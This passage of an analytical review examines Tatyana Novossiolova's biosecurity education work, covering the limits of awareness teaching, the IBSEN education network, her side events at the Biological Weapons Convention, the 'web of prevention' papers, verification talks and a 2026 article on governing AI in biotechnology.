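Critics can fairly object that a seminar will not deter someone who has decided to make a biological weapon. The guide itself gives the example of Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins was a specialist who knew the dangers of anthrax far better than any student would after an afternoon's teaching. The Soviet weapons programme also depended on highly educated people, and one of the handbook's test questions is about the crucial role senior scientists played in it.

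Smith and colleagues accept much of this. They write that awareness is essential but not sufficient, and has to work alongside other measures in a web of prevention. Novossiolova and Whitby concede the same in the guide's conclusion. On this view, education is mainly for the great majority of scientists who mean no harm, and who might notice a colleague's strange request or see a risk in their own project before it starts. In one exercise in the handbook, students act as a laboratory's biosafety committee after the anthrax letters and propose at least three measures to prevent misuse, with the danger from insiders in mind.

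This is a reasonable reply. If education works by making colleagues more alert, an evaluation should measure whether trained people notice and report more problems, which a quiz on definitions can't show.

The other half of the objection, that the results are hard to evaluate, is more difficult to answer. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody could count the ones that teaching had prevented. But researchers could still get useful evidence by assigning classes at random to lectures or teams, testing everyone again after a year, or checking whether participants' laboratories had started to review projects for possible misuse.

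The Bradford group knew that this was a weakness. In her 2015 slides, Novossiolova called for indicators of effectiveness and noted that the Convention's members had agreed in 2013 on the value of assessing the impact of education. Her co-author Giulio Mancini, who analysed the data for her charts, took up the subject in a doctorate at Bradford. In *Education and Security* (2016), he worked on tools for designing and evaluating education about deliberate disease. Whitby, Dando and colleagues developed the teaching method further in *Team-Based Learning and Threshold Concepts in Biological Security and Dual-Use* (2024), which Novossiolova did not co-author.

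### The education network

Dando has also returned to the nuclear model. In *Towards a International Biosecurity Education Network (IBSEN)*, Millett, Dando and Shang (2024) complain that education is still progressing very slowly and without an agreed plan. They propose an international network for teaching biosecurity and cite Novossiolova's paper with Pearson as a precedent. Kathryn Millett, the lead author, works for the consultancy Biosecure.

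Their main example is again the IAEA's network, which by 2022 had 198 members from 66 countries and international organisations. Any institution that teaches nuclear security, or plans to, can join. Members meet every year and work in three groups, which cover teaching materials, the training of university staff and promotion. The IAEA organises the meetings, runs the website and pays for much of this from its regular budget. The budget line that includes the network came to about 455,000 euros in 2023.

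The chemical weapons organisation's advisory board on education is more of a cautionary example. It has 15 members and an official mandate, but very little money for projects. Millett and colleagues found that members had paid some of the costs themselves, although the organisation has an annual budget of about 76 million euros. They conclude that a biosecurity network would need secure funding, a clear plan and a broad membership, much the same conditions Novossiolova set out in 2015. Her slides from that year also list an international education network among the short- and medium-term milestones.

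Novossiolova wanted states to lead the network, with money and long-term commitment. Instead, London Metropolitan University's Biological Security Research Centre founded the existing network in February 2024, according to *The International Biological Security Education Network* by Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues. A 2024 conference abstract by Magne and colleagues names a charity, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, as the funder. The Convention's small support unit could hardly take over the costs or run a network of 200 universities.

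Novossiolova's part in it seems indirect. She belongs to the London centre but is not an author of the 2024 proposal, and the university credits Shang and Dando in its public account of the network without mentioning her.

The network was still active in July 2025, when IBSEN (2025) published its fifth quarterly newsletter. That October, London Metropolitan University described the network as a pilot funded by charitable grants. It said the organisers hoped to link the network formally to the Convention before the next review conference, which is due by 2027. The network does not appear to have gained this link by late 2026.

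## Treaty meetings and policy papers: from the web of prevention to AI

Novossiolova wanted states to lead on biosecurity education, so she made her case at the Convention's meetings in Geneva. She spoke at side events as an outside expert and had no vote or seat in the negotiations.

| Date | Meeting | Title | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2013 | Meeting of Experts | Effective and Sustainable Biosecurity Education: The Benefits of Active Learning (with Mancini and Dando) | University of Bradford |
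| 11 August 2015 | Meeting of Experts | Enhancing Biosecurity Education: BioSecurity Textbook | University of Bradford |
| 15 December 2015 | Meeting of States Parties | Launch of the *Biological Security Education Handbook* | University of Bradford |
| 5 December 2017 | Meeting of States Parties | Enhancing Biological Security through Education and Awareness-Raising: Lessons from a Pilot Table-Top Exercise | Landau Network-Fondazione Volta |
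| 6 April 2022 | Preparatory Committee (online) | Talk on the place of biosecurity education in the Convention's science and technology review | Center for the Study of Democracy |

Her subject was always education, though the events had different sponsors. The British ambassador opened the December 2015 event, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. InterAcademy Partnership's *Biosecurity for All* (2022) lists the sponsors of the 2022 event as the Chinese mission in Geneva and the partnership itself, a network of more than 140 science academies. Interest from both Britain and China is useful in a body that makes decisions by consensus.

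Even this limited role for outsiders is not guaranteed. In December 2023 the United Kingdom accused Russia of continuing to try to undermine the right of observers, including non-governmental organisations, to take part in the discussions (United Kingdom, 2023). London Metropolitan University held a side event on its education network in August 2025. Shang spoke for the university's research centre, and Novossiolova was not a listed speaker.

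### Traces in the Convention's documents

The clearest sign that Novossiolova's work reached governments is *Awareness-raising, education and outreach*, a December 2017 working paper by Ukraine, Japan and the United Kingdom. Much of it describes a British-funded project, begun in 2014, to bring biosecurity teaching into Ukrainian universities. The project team translated her handbook and the Bradford guide into Ukrainian, and the three governments call these books "the cornerstone for developing the teaching of biosecurity in Ukraine". Three universities, in Odesa, Dnipro and Chernivtsi, tried out a module using team-based learning. By the end of the project, 43 universities had taken part and 25 had confirmed that they were adding all or part of the module to their courses.

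This is better evidence of her influence than anything in the handbook itself. But Britain, which co-signed the paper praising the guide and the project, had helped pay for both. A working paper also gives only the views of the governments that submit it. This paper's recommendations call for suitable teaching materials in general, not hers specifically.

Her work is less clearly linked to the text that all the members agreed on. In August 2013 Novossiolova and colleagues told delegates about the benefits of active learning. At that year's Meeting of States Parties, the members agreed on the value of "taking full advantage of active learning techniques", which Novossiolova quoted in her 2015 slides. The talk may have helped, but nothing shows that the phrase came from it. The US National Academies had recommended similar methods in 2010, so delegates could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

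### The web of prevention

Education is one part of a wider policy argument that Novossiolova made with Whitby, Dando and Pearson in a November 2019 paper, which updates an article Pearson published in *JAMA* in 1997. Pearson had argued that concerns about international security and the environment were separately pushing states to control disease, and that the resulting rules would reinforce each other. At the time, negotiators were working on a protocol to strengthen the Convention, and the Convention on Biological Diversity had recently come into force. The protocol talks collapsed in 2001, so half of the development he was counting on never happened. In 2019 he and his co-authors still found his conclusion sound, though his involvement meant this was hardly an independent assessment.

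In 1993 Pearson had already written of a "web of deterrence" made up of verifiable arms control, export controls, protection against attack and a firm international response. Novossiolova and colleagues widened the web to cover disease of any origin and sorted its parts into two groups. The biosafety group consists of rules on health, food, biodiversity, and the safe handling and transport of microbes. The biosecurity group includes the Convention, the Geneva Protocol, the chemical weapons treaty, export controls, guidance on laboratory security, and Security Council Resolution 1540. That resolution, from 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

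The strands reinforce one another partly because the same work can serve two purposes. Under the International Health Regulations, states must be able to detect and report outbreaks, and a surveillance system built for influenza could also detect an attack. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises laboratories to keep an inventory of valuable biological materials, control who has access and record transfers, which helps against both carelessness and theft. Some strands also fill gaps in others. Resolution 1540 covers terrorists, whom the Convention does not mention. The Convention forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and the Australia Group, an informal forum of about 40 states, puts this ban into practice by listing microbes and equipment that need an export licence.

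Novossiolova and her co-authors ask states to do four things:

- join all the binding agreements
- pass on results promptly between negotiations on health, the environment and disarmament
- set up informal forums that bring in scientists, industry and campaign groups
- carry out all the strands together at national level

Progress on the first is easy to measure by counting members. In October 2019 the Convention had 183 members and the chemical weapons treaty 193. The Cartagena Protocol, which covers the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries, had 172, but its supplement on liability for damage had only 45. The authors expect states that join an agreement to be more likely to carry it out. The Soviet Union does not fit this expectation well. It ran its secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Convention and one of the three governments the treaty names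 as its official keepers.

The other requests are vaguer. The authors do not say which strands a poor country with few specialists should start with or who should pay.

In *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (2021), Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues revised the argument for a journal during the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept the four requests, dropped the membership table, and called the two groups "regimes" instead of "instruments". They also made counter-terrorism a separate biosecurity strand. The most important addition is a passage on the disputed origin of COVID-19, which they use to show that investigators may never establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. This uncertainty strengthens the case for measures that work whatever the cause, but it also means that an attacker might escape blame. Novossiolova and her colleagues do not pursue that problem,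 although they acknowledge that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to a deliberate outbreak.

### Education and the review of science

The Convention's members also have to keep up with biology, since techniques unknown in 1975 may offer new ways to make a weapon. Novossiolova, Shang and Dando (2021), in *Biological Security Education, Awareness, and Outreach as Essential Elements*, argue that education belongs in this review of science and technology. They point out that researchers may not see dual-use problems, because these often involve misuse by third parties. This implies that a review that depends on scientists to report worrying advances will miss those they do not recognise.

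As a practical step, they proposed that the members endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership had drawn up the guidelines, and China and Pakistan had already asked the members to endorse them. London Metropolitan University's *Statement on Biological Security Education to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) repeated the request on 4 April. Novossiolova was one of six academics who supported the statement, and she gave her talk two days later. The Ninth Review Conference, at the end of that year, did not endorse the guidelines in its final document.

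The 2021 paper gives little detail on how education would improve the review. Much of it is about the cartoons, including a trial in a university seminar in Argentina, where students found them easy to understand. It gives no example of an advance that a review would have missed if trained scientists had not noticed it.

Another article in the same magazine, *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention at the 9th Review Conference*, has better evidence that governments want help in this area. Biological risk management accounted for 31.4 per cent of requests in the Convention's assistance database, and capacity building, training and education for another 29.4 per cent. Some of these governments may only have wanted safer laboratories rather than lessons on misuse.

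### Verification and the current talks

One objection to the web of prevention is that it cannot show whether a government is secretly making biological weapons. A government that breaks the treaty can ignore its own laws, and locking up pathogens does not help if the laboratory works for the army. The UN Secretary-General can send investigators to examine the alleged use of a biological weapon, but not to search for hidden stocks.

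Novossiolova and her co-authors do not answer this directly. In 2019 they acknowledged that the Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance, and listed the information that states exchange to reduce suspicion. They also wrote that a traditional disarmament approach "alone" could hardly deal with the spread of biotechnology, which suggests they see the web as an addition to verification rather than a replacement. In the 2021 version they argued that treaties remind states of the reputational, economic and political consequences of breaking the rules, but a state faces those consequences only if someone finds out. Pearson's 1993 version dealt with this better because verifiable arms control was one of its strands. The later web still includes the treaty but has no means of verifying compliance, probably because there was little to include after the protocol failed.

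Verification has since returned to the agenda. At the 2022 review conference, the United States, which had rejected the draft protocol in 2001, spoke positively of "verification measures". According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), which reports on the meetings, the United States had not done so for many review conferences.

The chair of the working group that the conference had set up circulated drafts of possible measures on 6 May and 28 July 2025, according to London Metropolitan University's *From Concept to Action* (2025). The drafts allow for legally binding measures and include an international education network, an idea that Novossiolova had listed among her milestones ten years earlier. The drafts were the chair's own, and no state had to accept them. NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, listed a further session for 8 to 12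 December 2025.

In late 2026 the Convention still has no inspectorate or verification protocol. The next formal chance for a top-level decision is the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 the US president told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but gave little detail about how it would work.

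### Governing AI in biotechnology

Two of Novossiolova's joint publications from 2026 deal with AI and biotechnology. She is the first of eight authors of a chapter on responsible use and benefit-sharing in a NATO-series book. *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) is an article in *EMBO Reports*. She is thirteenth of its 17 authors, who include people from the US Army Corps of Engineers, the RAND research institute and the European Commission. The article presents a joint argument, so readers cannot tell which parts are hers.

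The group is mainly concerned with deep learning, a kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data, such as genetic sequences. Deep learning works very fast. In one study the group cites, researchers used machine learning to find 161,979 previously unrecognised viruses in public databases. But even the developers of a deep learning system may not be able to explain how it reached its result.

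Trump and colleagues base their case on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to write good rules. By the time they know enough, companies, laboratories and customers depend on it, and rules are much harder to impose. Deep learning makes this worse by giving governments less time to think. In her thesis, Novossiolova had made a similar point about the bird flu experiments.

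The urgency depends on what AI can do. The group judges that AI's dangerous biological capabilities remain limited because data are scarce, biology is complicated and designs still need laboratory testing. The group relies on a National Academies report from early 2025, which found that AI tools could not yet design a new virus from scratch. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Neither development shows that a novice could make such a weapon, but the group's reassurance looked dated soon after publication.

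They also exaggerate in the other direction, describing one experiment as a "successful weaponization" of a drug-discovery system when the researchers had only generated designs for toxic molecules on a computer and had not made any.

The group thinks governments could act too early or too late. Strict early limits on data or software could hold back medicines and crops, and might push developers to countries with weaker rules. Waiting avoids these problems, but harm may occur before governments act, and they may lose their chance to shape the technology.

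To avoid both, the group wants to combine hard law (binding rules such as treaties and statutes) with soft law (voluntary guidelines, standards and codes of conduct). Their main example of hard law is the Convention. It binds its members, but they say that updating it takes far too long because it requires consensus among all 183 of them. The Convention had 189 members by then. Members do run their review conferences by consensus, but the treaty's text allows an amendment to take effect, for the states that accept it, once a majority has done so. Still, the failure of the protocol after years of negotiation supports the point about speed.

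Their main example of soft law is the screening of DNA orders. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium check whether a customer has ordered a dangerous sequence. They can update their lists and detection software quickly, but a company outside the consortium can ignore its standards.

The group goes further, saying that soft law has proved more effective than hard law at managing the risks of new biotechnology. The support for this is weak. They say in one place that voluntary measures do not cover everyone who matters, and in another that such measures can cover an industry more broadly than mandatory rules. They cite the same 2020 paper, by the same lead author, for both. Even broad coverage would show only that companies had adopted a standard, not that the standard had prevented misuse.

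Their solution is "adaptive governance", in which officials review rules regularly and can replace one part without rewriting the rest. The group wants governments to put as much effort into detection and delay as they already put into preventing harm and defending against it. Detection could mean using AI to search scientific papers and patents for signs of misuse. Delay could mean releasing a technology in stages or pausing it while experts study the risks. However, a pause in one country may send the work to another, which brings back part of the earlier problem.

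They also want people to keep control of automated design and testing. This is sensible, but a person who cannot understand how a system reached its answer may simply approve it. Reviewers would need training to recognise a dangerous result. The group does not discuss such training, which is surprising because Novossiolova has worked on it for so long.

Finally, because a worldwide agreement is unlikely, the group proposes coalitions of willing states that share information and set standards for others to adopt later. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985 and had 43 members by 2021, is an encouraging precedent because its export lists give governments a common standard without a new treaty. But neither Russia nor China is a member.
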